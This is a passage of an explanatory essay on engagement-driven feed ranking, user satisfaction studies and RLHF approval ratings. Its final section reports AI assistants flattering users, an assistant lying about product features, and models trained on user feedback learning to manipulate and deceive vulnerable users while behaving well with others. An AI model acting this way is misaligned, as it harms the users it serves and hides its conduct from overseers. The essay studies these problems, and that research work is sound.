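The formula measures system 2's utility. Kleinberg and colleagues say they treat its preferences as the person's "actual" ones and system 1's as an obstacle. But the woman may enjoy the extra videos. If each one gave her pleasure worth 1, as much as the reading she is missing, and if that pleasure counted, her utility would stay at 10 however long she watched. Doubts about the inner rational agent apply here too, since it isn't obvious that the self who wanted ten videos should overrule the self who is enjoying the fourteenth.

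For many users, it is still reasonable to assume that system 2 is right about what is good for them. Someone who puts her phone in another room before bed is acting on her system 2 preferences, and it would be strange to tell her that she is wrong about which preferences are really hers. But the model starts from this assumption and derives what follows from it, so it can't show that the assumption is true.

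The model also assumes that the user correctly estimates how much a visit will be worth to her, lapses included, though she needn't know *p* or *q*. This limits the harm, because she doesn't make a visit that she can see will leave her worse off. Suppose instead that she believes *p* is 0.5 when it is really 0.95. She expects a utility of 9, but her sessions average 29 videos and give her a utility of −9. If she never learns this, she will keep coming back, and the company won't see even a sudden departure that would suggest something is wrong. She can also end up in a harmful session when a friend sends her a video through another app, because, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, system 2 then has no opportunity to refuse the visit.

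The user quits abruptly in this model because of a simplifying assumption that system 2 loses interest all at once. In a variant, each video is worth a fixed fraction less to system 2 than the one before. As *p* rises, system 2 plans to leave earlier because it expects to overrun, so session length repeatedly climbs and then drops. The user's utility still falls as the videos become more compulsive, but some of the warning signs appear earlier.

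The user in this model can stay away, or leave when system 2 has control, but she can't influence what the app offers her. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives her that influence. System 2 can refuse individual recommendations, and an algorithm that maximizes engagement learns from the refusals. System 1 determines how long she stays with the recommendations she accepts. One example is a listener who wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. If a recommendation of the singer keeps her listening for twenty tracks and calm music for five, she has to turn the singer down more than three times in four before the algorithm gets more listening by recommending calm music.

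Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali finds that only users who look far enough ahead gain by steering the algorithm, while the rest end up serving its objective. A small, deliberately unrewarding signal, such as an extra click, can greatly reduce the foresight they need, because it lets them register system 2's disinterest without giving up the music. The result depends on the algorithm responding optimally to users' strategies, which is a generous assumption but probably becomes more realistic every year.

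Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that videos don't change the people who watch them. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that habits may matter a great deal, and their formula can mislead if habits form. Suppose the woman is at the point where *p* is 10/11 and her utility is zero. She spends so many evenings on the app that she loses touch with friends and stops reading, and *W* falls from 1 to 0.5. Her utility according to the formula rises from 0 to 10 even though the app has not improved, because the formula measures how much better the app is than her alternatives, which have become worse.

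In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) describes a feedback loop: what people do becomes training data, the trained system determines what they see next, and what they see affects what they do. She also argues that impulsive reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments because they are quicker, more frequent and more alike from person to person. A system trained to predict behavior would then tend to favor content that sets off such reactions. If she is right, a company could raise *p* just by pursuing predictive accuracy. She offers this as a framework for research. The step from "easier to predict" to "shown more often" most needs testing, because a system could also predict very accurately that a user will ignore something.

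### When the motive is the problem

Other economists model companies that knowingly make their services addictive and have no false beliefs about their users for a survey to correct. In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2023) describe platforms that compete for attention and choose how addictive to make their services. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but it gives people who have joined more reason to spend another minute there. More competition can then harm consumers. According to the 2022 version of the paper, this happens when attention is scarce, because platforms make their services more addictive to take time from their rivals, and a limit on use may leave consumers better off.

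*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) traces the harm to the weight a platform gives likes and shares when it ranks articles, a weight similar to those X has published. In the model, people read news about a disputed question of fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. The platform ranks articles by popularity, counting each click as 1 and each like or share as an additional η. People mostly click on articles from their own side, and those with extreme views are more likely to like or share what they read. A higher η therefore moves extreme articles up the ranking, where more people, including moderates, click on them.

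Raising η increases total clicks, likes and shares, so a platform that profits from engagement will want a high η. A higher η also increases misinformation, which Germano and colleagues define as the average distance between the articles people click on and the truth, and polarization, the distance between what the two sides click on. In their simulations, moving η from 0 to 100 raised misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarization from 1.8 to 2.8. They propose taxing each like and share, which would make a high η less profitable.

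This harm can occur even if no one has an impulsive side. A reader who shares an extreme article may want to do so on reflection and still be glad of it a year later. The harm falls mostly on other people, whose feeds now carry the article. Germano and colleagues therefore describe their tax as a correction for the harm platforms impose on society, not as a way to protect users from their own choices.

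Germano and colleagues' result depends heavily on who shares content. If people with moderate views are just as likely to share as people with extreme ones, a higher η reduces both misinformation and polarization, because most people's views lie fairly close to the truth. The researchers think this may be true of entertainment and other non-political content. They also report that survey evidence from Italy and the United States on Facebook's 2018 ranking change fits their main prediction.

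The two explanations call for different remedies. A tax on likes wouldn't tell a well-meaning company how much of her viewing the woman had wanted. A survey might, but a company that depends on advertising could use the answers to work out how far it can push her before she quits. With the numbers in the table, a company that knew everything about her and cared only about her viewing time would set *p* at 10/11, and so would the well-meaning company that knew only how long she stayed. An outsider who saw only the feed couldn't tell them apart. A better test would be to give both companies reliable figures on how much of her viewing she had wanted and see which of them lowered *p*.

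## What studies of feeds show about clicks, satisfaction and regret

Companies rarely publish figures on how much of what users view is content they wanted to see, so outside researchers have tried to measure it. Some asked people about the posts in their feeds. Others hid posts, or paid people to spend less time on their apps, and recorded what changed. On the whole, they found that what people engage with differs from what satisfies them, but the average gap is modest and depends heavily on the content.

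### What users say about the posts a feed picks

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared two versions of the same person's Twitter feed. For each of 806 American users recruited in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The second set depended on whom the user chose to follow, but not on a prediction of what they would click. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

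Compared with the chronological set, Twitter's ranking raised both partisanship and hostility toward political opponents by 0.24 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers are spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, a rise of that size would move a typical tweet from the middle of the chronological set to about its 59th percentile. Anger rose by 0.47 SD. Readers also felt worse about the other political side after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 SD.

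Users still rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 SD (about the 52nd percentile), but they rated the political tweets in the ranked feed 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological feed (about the 43rd percentile). The ranked feed might therefore be better for someone who mainly follows knitters and birdwatchers, while someone who follows politicians might be better off with the newest posts first. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed keeps people on the site longer, but that extra time was a poor guide to whether the ranking had improved the political part of anyone's feed.

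The participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey and more likely to be Democrats (56 percent against 43 percent). The study also compared feeds at one moment, so it can't show whether the effects last. Milli and colleagues point to a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and others, which found that changing the ranking had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents over up to three months. The finding about content is better supported. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), a separate study, also found that the ranking favored emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

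Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They asked about nineteen values, such as caring, tradition and protecting nature, rather than about individual posts, and had an AI model label which of these values each post expressed. They then used a rank correlation to compare each user's ranking of the values with the ranking in that user's feed. The correlation is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

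Posts from accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the "For You" ranking promoted values that correlated negatively with the user's own (−0.15). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

To find the cause, Epstein and colleagues looked at what users did during the next day. Likes and reposts correlated with people's values, at 0.22 to 0.41. Replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply to posts they object to. If so, a system that weights replies heavily would learn to show people more of what they argue with. This explanation fits what Bernstein told Stanford HAI about angry replies, but there is little evidence for it. The researchers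 had 961 labeled acts of engagement from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8 percent of engagement, which suggests about 65 replies. They say future work must test the mechanism directly.

People may want to see posts that clash with their values. A woman who cares about rivers may want to read a mining company's announcement and be glad afterwards that she replied to it. The question about wanting to see similar tweets is a closer measure of satisfaction than a comparison of values, but neither shows whether reading the post did her any good.

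### Quick choices and slow ones

If impulsive behavior causes the gap, the gap should be wider where people act quickly. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this by comparing two Facebook features, News Feed, which ranked friends' posts, and People You May Know, which ranked suggested new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users said they took more time and care over adding a friend than over reacting to a post.

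For the main study, 662 American users shared their screens in a video call. Among the first sixty posts in their feed, they rated those from people on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7, and interviewers noted each poster's apparent race. Users were not told that the study concerned race, and none of the fifty asked to guess its purpose mentioned it. Among posts that a user rated equally, those by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher. The researchers detected no bias in the friend suggestions, which 436 of the users went through. They also studied 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. Posts by friends of the user's own religion ranked 1.11 places higher, and the researchers again detected no bias in the friend suggestions.

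The users' own ratings showed almost no preference for their own group, so the bias in the ranking didn't reflect what they said they wanted. Among 104 Americans for whom Agan and colleagues had records of recent activity, the share of posts by people of the user's own race was:

| Posts | Own-race share |
|---|---|
| The ten she most wanted to see | 44.7% |
| The first ten that Facebook showed her | 50.5% |
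| The ten she had most recently reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

Facebook's ranking fell between what users said they wanted and what they did, but the shift was small, at one place in sixty. Kleinberg and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the audit, overstate it when they write that a Hindu user in India finds posts by Muslim friends "much lower in the feed". Still, an own-race post from the quarter that users least wanted to see ranked about as high as a post by a friend of another race from the next quarter up. If a whole quarter's difference in users' stated wishes moved a post by only about one place, Facebook's order can have followed those wishes only loosely.

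The two rankings differ in more than speed, and the researchers also asked users how much they wanted to see a post but how *familiar* they were with a suggested friend. To isolate the effect of speed, Agan and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which 981 people chose four films from a list of recommendations by named strangers. Some had five minutes and a fast-moving clock that showed milliseconds, while the rest had fifteen minutes and a calmer clock. The names were randomly assigned to the recommendations, so they carried no information about the films. People in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender's name suggested their own group. For people with more time, the difference was 1.4 points.

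The researchers then trained one ranking system on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first system placed own-group recommendations 2.7 places above the others, while the second placed them about 1 place above. A small difference in choices can become a larger one in rank because a ranking reflects only the order of the scores, not how close they are. If a system predicts that 18.1 percent of people will choose one film and 18.0 percent another, it always ranks the first film higher.

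A repeat with 753 white men gave less clear results. The men showed no significant preference for their own group in either condition, and the estimate was slightly smaller when they were hurried (0.5 points) than when they weren't (0.8). The ranking trained on hurried choices still favored own-group names by more places (3.3) than the ranking trained on unhurried choices (1.9). The experiments give fair support to the idea that hurried choices are worse training data, but they don't show how much of Facebook's bias came from haste.

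### Ranking by what users say

Agan and colleagues, like Kleinberg and colleagues, suggest using small surveys to find the kinds of content for which engagement is misleading. A company could then correct the ranking for all users, including those it did not survey.

Meta has built something similar for Facebook Reels, which it described in January 2026. It trains a model on answers to one question, which it shows to a random sample of users while they watch: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta converts the answers to yes or no. The model's inputs include the main ranking system's forecasts of behavior. It learns which combinations of those forecasts go with a yes, so in the notation of the opening section it is an attempt to get from *C* to part of *M*.

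Meta compared the model with its earlier rules of thumb for guessing users' interests. *Precision* is the share of videos marked as a match that users also called a match, and *recall* is the share of users' matches that the method found. Precision rose from 48.3 to 63.2 percent, recall from 45.4 to 66.1 percent, and overall accuracy from 59.5 to 71.5 percent. Taken together, these figures imply that users called about 39 percent of the test videos a match. For every 1,000 videos, that works out roughly as follows:

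| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as a match, and the user agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Marked as a match, but the user disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| Not marked, but the user called it a match | 215 | 133 |
| Not marked, and the user agreed | 416 | 456 |

Predicting that no video matched would have been correct about 61 percent of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules were. The new model is clearly better, but users say more than a third of the videos it marks as matches don't fit their interests.

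Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. These are the company's own figures, and Meta says it still has work to do to reduce bias in its survey sampling. If the figures are accurate, a company can ask users what they want, act on the answers and also increase engagement.

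This doesn't show that users were better off. The survey question is about one video, so the woman in the two-system model could give every video a 5 and still watch fourteen when she had wanted ten. Meta reports that people used Reels more, but not whether they were glad of the extra time. The survey score also has a limited role. Meta says it gives a "modest boost" to videos of high predicted interest, and the ten significant predictions the company listed for Reels that June were all about behavior.

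Milli and colleagues tried ranking tweets by stated preference alone. They kept the ten tweets each reader most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty she had judged, breaking ties at random. The new list was less angry, less partisan and happier than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on her own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

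In the chronological feeds, which reflected people's own choice of accounts, 11 percent of political tweets came from the other side. Twitter's engagement ranking raised that to 16 percent, and ranking by what people said they wanted reversed part of the increase. Readers probably miss little if they stop seeing insults from strangers, but if they stop seeing every argument against their own views, they may be worse informed even though they are quite satisfied.

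There were only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to keep. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side. That rule relies on a judgment about what is good for readers, or for public debate, that the readers had not made.

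### Hiding the posts that people click on

In the summer of 2022, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three other researchers tested whether people engage less with social media when unpleasant posts are removed. They did this without the companies' help, as one of them recounts in ProMarket, by asking 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid posts and comments that an algorithm predicted at least two in ten readers would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

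Over six weeks, people whose feeds had toxic material filtered out spent about 9 percent less time on Facebook each day and saw and clicked fewer advertisements. An index of engagement across the three sites fell by 0.054 standard deviations. People spent some of the freed time on other sites such as Reddit. Their own posts were also less toxic, though the extension did not alter what they wrote. The platforms kept offering them as much toxic material as before, so the rankings don't seem to have adjusted within the six weeks.

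To check whether lower engagement meant that the extension had made its users worse off, the researchers showed posts of varying toxicity to 4,120 people in a separate survey experiment. More toxic posts made people 18 percent more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much money each person would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts, on the assumption that people demand more to read what they dislike. The answers were mixed, and only some toxic posts lowered welfare on this measure. Engagement is still a doubtful proxy for value, since clicks rose whether or not people wanted more of the same, but the results don't show that users hated what they clicked on.

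Showing people less hostility doesn't always reduce engagement. Milli and colleagues cite a Twitter experiment by Piccardi and others in which moving hostile posts down the feed left people's likes and shares unchanged. This needn't conflict with the results of hiding posts, because hiding a post leaves people with less to look at, while moving it down puts other posts in its place. Likes and shares are also a narrower measure of engagement than time spent.

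### Paying people to stay away

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, tested whether people would be better off using Facebook less, which surveys about individual posts can't show. They had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants spent less time online and more time with family and friends, as well as more time watching television alone. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations on an index of survey answers. They also knew less about the news, were less politically polarized, and used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

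The well-being effect would move an average person from about the 50th to the 54th percentile. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put it at 25 to 40 percent of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help and individual therapy. A later study, in which people deactivated Facebook or Instagram for an additional five weeks, found an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations.

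In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure how much more people use apps than they want to, with an experiment on about 2,000 American adults in 2020. An app recorded the time participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered one random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Separately, they gave another random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. The limits took effect the next day and usually couldn't be lifted on the spot.

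The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the money stopped, people still used the apps 19 minutes less each day than the control group, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This suggests the apps are habit-forming, since using them less seems to have made people want them less. The limits people could set for themselves cut use by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks, though nobody was paid to set any. At the end, 78 percent of the group still had limits strict enough to restrict their use. People were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the limit-setting tool for three weeks.

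The limits are valuable evidence because they are choices. Someone who tells an interviewer that she wants to use her phone less may only be saying what she thinks she ought to say, but if she gives up money for a lock on her phone, she expects to use it more than she wants to. However, the survey walked participants through setting limits to match their stated ideal, and the researchers suspect that the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

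The researchers estimated that self-control problems, meaning that people use the apps more than they would have chosen in advance, caused 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes removed by the limits because the estimate also includes habit formation, where each minute of unplanned use today makes people want more tomorrow. The 48 minutes comes from a model that combines both effects and removes the self-control problem permanently.

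The figure depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade. The researchers also assumed that the limits eliminated the self-control problem entirely. If the limits only reduced it, the true figure would be higher. The participants had volunteered through advertisements, and the experiment took place just after the pandemic began, before short videos had spread to most of the big apps.

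Self-control problems added an average of 48 minutes a day, but they added less than ten minutes for 22 percent of participants and more than a hundred for 13 percent. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues put the average loss to users at about $4.62 over three weeks. If that is the cost of all 48 daily minutes, users lost roughly 27 cents for each hour of unwanted use, so most of those hours must have been nearly worth having. People can also be much better off for having a platform they overuse. Allcott and colleagues estimate that a single platform provides Americans with between $50 billion and over $300 billion of value a year, far more than the $20.3 billion loss they attribute to overuse.

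Paying people to cut down raised an index of well-being by 0.09 SD. The limits raised it by 0.04 SD, which was not distinguishable from no effect. The gains came mostly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety, and participants cut down on social media rather than quitting. Kleinberg and colleagues nevertheless cite this experiment, along with an earlier one, as showing that people cut off from social media end up happier. Six weeks or less of lighter use may be too short to change how satisfied people are with their lives.

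### How far to trust surveys and regret

Most of these studies compare behavior with what people say, but habits and pressures affect survey answers too. Black participants in the Facebook audit tended to give higher ratings than white participants, so Agan and colleagues rescaled each person's answers around that person's average. Someone rating her twentieth tweet may be bored enough to click anything, so Milli and colleagues used attention checks. Answers also depend on the question. The studies measure different attitudes, such as being willing to see more tweets like this one, finding that a video matches one's interests, and asking for extra money to read something unpleasant. Someone could be willing to see more reports like a gruesome one from a war, and say it matches her interests, but still want extra money to read it.

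*Digital Addiction* includes something close to a measure of regret. The researchers asked people whether they had used their phones too much over the past three weeks and, if so, how much they would ideally have cut down. About 42 percent wanted no change, and about 40 percent would have cut their use by more than a fifth. The answers were informative, because the payments and limits did more good for people who had said they wanted to cut down. But part of that benefit may have come from the regret itself, since someone who thinks she uses her phone too much will probably feel better about herself when she uses it less, whether or not it was harming her.

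People can also regret things that were good for them and feel no regret about things that were bad for them. A new mother may feel guilty about reading an online group at two in the morning because she has read that screens are bad for her, even though the group's advice got her through the week. A man who spends every evening on furious political threads may think he is staying informed and regret nothing. A feed trained to minimize regret would stop showing her the group and keep showing him the threads.

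In the Facebook deactivation experiment, people who had spent four weeks off Facebook put a lower monetary value on it than they otherwise would have. From this, Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual measures may overstate what the service is worth to its users. Perhaps the break taught people that they could do without Facebook. Or perhaps they had lost touch with the groups and conversations that made it worth opening, in which case the higher value was right for the life they had before. Asking them again wouldn't settle which explanation is correct, and their valuation would probably change again after four weeks back on Facebook.

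## Approval ratings as a measure of help from AI assistants

Companies that make AI assistants such as ChatGPT ask people what they think of an answer. Users can give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the companies pay other people to compare answers. Like the survey question Meta uses for Reels, these ratings should be better evidence than a click, because someone has stopped to judge. But people usually judge within a minute or two, before anyone has acted on the answer, and the company may then use their ratings to train the assistant to write answers that people approve of.

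### From a rater's pick to a score

An assistant begins as a language model trained on a vast amount of text. Developers then adjust how it answers, partly by a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A rater sees a question with two answers and picks the one she prefers. From many such picks, developers train a second system, the reward model, to give every answer a score, *r*. The standard method relates scores to picks by a logistic function:

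P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50 percent. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible under this formula. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers.

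In the notation of the opening section, *X* is the question with its two answers, *C* is the rater's choice, and the reward model estimates P(*C* | *X*). The assistant is therefore trained toward a prediction of what a rater would choose, and the rater is often not the person who needs the help.

Suppose a man asks whether he should put his savings into opening a café. One answer calls the plan inspiring and offers tips on décor. The other says that rent would take 40 percent of any plausible sales and suggests finding cheaper premises first. If 65 of 100 raters pick the flattering answer, the reward model fits their preferences exactly by scoring that answer 0.62 higher.

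Suppose that before this training the assistant gave the frank answer 70 percent of the time and the flattering one 30 percent. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original behavior. With a penalty of strength β, the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.62/β). If β is 1, the assistant flatters him 44 percent of the time. If β is 0.2, it flatters him about 90 percent of the time, although more than a third of the raters preferred the frank answer.

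The reward model correctly predicts that 65 percent of raters will pick the flattering answer, so a more accurate model wouldn't help the man. The scores don't show whether either answer is good for him, because adding 10 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged. They also don't show how much is at stake. Raters who picked the flattering answer may have only slightly preferred its warmer tone, while the others may have run cafés and expected him to go bankrupt, but each pick counts once.

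### The GPT-4o update

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please. The update, to the GPT-4o model, reached all users by April 25, and OpenAI began reversing it on April 28. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short first explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

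In a fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it trains its models on several reward signals at once. These reflect, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. As with X's feed, someone has to decide how much weight each signal gets, and OpenAI did not publish those weights.

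OpenAI's April update to ChatGPT added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI called this signal "often useful", since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it also said user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift toward flattery. It believed that the new signal, together with other changes, including new ways of using fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal.

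OpenAI had also relied on user approval when it decided to launch the new version. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company sided with the users. It had no launch test for sycophancy, researchers' term for excessive agreement and flattery. Both the training and the trial relied on approval, so the trial was unlikely to catch answers that people liked but that were bad for them.

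Users' judgment still had some value. User feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the following weekend, when it concluded that something was wrong. People may notice over several days of use what they miss when they rate one flattering answer.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared people's ratings of an assistant before and after they learned how its advice turned out. The assistant helps a shopper choose among three products whose details only it can see. In one example, the shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it, but an assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did.

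At the end of the chat, that lie makes a better impression than the truth. Liang and colleagues score a purchase as −1 if it fails the shopper's requirement and 0 if she buys nothing. If the product meets the requirement, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid, so the cheapest suitable one scores 1. If the lie leaves her 90 percent sure that she has found the cheapest 8K set, she expects a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. With an honest assistant, she would have expected 0, the score for buying nothing. When the television arrives and turns out not to be 8K, she scores −1 instead of the 0 she would have scored if the assistant had told the truth.

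To address this, the researchers simulate what happens after the purchase and show the result to whoever gives the feedback, a method they call *hindsight* feedback. The simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the shopper, so the assistant can't earn a higher rating by raising her hopes. The researchers trained one version of the assistant on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback. For both, another language model stood in for the human judges.

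They then tested the two assistants on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, questioned an assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

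| Assistant trained on | Rating at once | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

People advised by the first assistant did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, but the immediate ratings of the assistants were almost identical. An analyst who had only those ratings would have called the assistants equally good.

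Among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant, those who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have made better purchases. Among similar shoppers who used the other assistant and answered the same question on the same scale, the researchers found no significant relation between immediate ratings and the quality of purchases. How well a rating tracks help therefore depends partly on whether developers have trained the assistant to raise that rating.

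In the experiment, the researchers assigned each shopper her requirement, so they knew what a good purchase was and she could learn whether she had made one. Real life lacks this advantage. The retired man didn't know that his adviser was losing his savings, and he still wouldn't have known a year later, so he would have given her five stars both times.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, made the same comparison outside the laboratory. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. If an email on a similar subject turned up later, the extension asked them to rate the conversation again. Over two weeks it captured 182 conversations, and people rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart.

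When the study's eight participants rated answers a second time, they changed their trust ratings 40 times, 32 of them downward. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy on ChatGPT's word, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject. The researchers also compared ratings of relevance, accuracy, clarity and harmfulness, but only the change in trust was statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). Even if none of the five ratings had really changed, five independent comparisons would have about a 23 percent chance of producing at least one result below 0.05. The researchers call their findings exploratory, and eight people are too few to show how often ratings fall. The study does show that second ratings can be collected in ordinary use.

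### People who like being told they are right

Someone who asks an AI assistant whether she treated her brother badly can't check the answer as easily as a shopper can check a purchase. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Across eleven leading models, they found that assistants endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

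The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being one of those posters and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight rounds with an assistant that had been instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. The table compares the flattering version with the critical one. The last two rows come from a preprint of the same title by Cheng and colleagues (2025), which covers two of the experiments.

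| Difference made by flattery | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Own quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Intention to use the assistant again | +13% | +13% |

Participants also trusted the flattering assistant more, and described it as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. In the remaining experiment, the effects were much the same whether the researchers said a reply came from a person or an AI.

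A nine percent higher rating is a small difference, but training can turn it into a large change in behavior, as the café example showed. If flattering replies get even slightly higher ratings most of the time, a reward model fitted to those ratings will score them higher.

It is less certain how much harm the flattery did, particularly in the live chats. The experiment compared a flattering assistant with one instructed to find the person's conduct unjustified, and it included no neutral adviser. Some of the difference may have come from the critical assistant talking people out of a fair view of themselves. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody established who had been at fault. A woman whose colleague has bullied her for years may be better off with the assistant that tells her she did nothing wrong. The imagined quarrels are stronger evidence of bad judgment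 because outsiders had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, but the participants in that experiment had no relationship to lose.

The experiments also measured intentions only once and did not track whether anyone apologized or whether an apology helped. Part of any harm would fall on the brother or the colleague, who never rates the conversation.

### Approval in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the authors work. They used software that summarized conversations without showing researchers the text, and flagged those that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really her own, or act in ways that didn't fit her values. In some, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting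 him. In others, it wrote a person's romantic messages word for word over fifty or more exchanges, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before sending them.

Severe cases were rare. The most common severe kind, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Among conversations that users had rated, those flagged as moderate or severe got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes scored the more disempowering of two answers higher.

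These labels measure potential harm, because the researchers could rarely see what people did next. Some users came back and said they regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, and one said "it wasn't me". But a thumbs-up on a flagged conversation may not be a mistake. Sharma and colleagues allow that some people may want to hand over certain decisions, and a shy man who gets help with a difficult message may be right to be grateful. People who leave feedback may also differ from those who don't.

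A high average approval rating can hide the worst cases. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the vulnerable users. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognize and target them while behaving properly with the rest.

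This can happen because a training target built on approval doesn't require the assistant to treat everyone alike. If honest answers please 98 of 100 users and manipulation pleases the other two, the assistant gets the most approval by being honest with the 98 and manipulating the two. A company that checks the results could miss this, since a random sample of 50 conversations with different users has about a 36 percent chance of including none of the affected 2 percent. The users in this experiment were simulated, so the result shows that such training can produce this behavior, but not how often it happens in real products. Training on feedback can also change what users want, which causes further problems covered in a later section.

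### Where a rating is good evidence

In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue for a change in how developers train assistants, but they accept immediate preference as a reasonable target for coding, summarizing, finding information and many other work tasks. They say it works when people can judge success at once. For example, a programmer who asks for a script to rename her files can run it and see whether it worked before she rates it.

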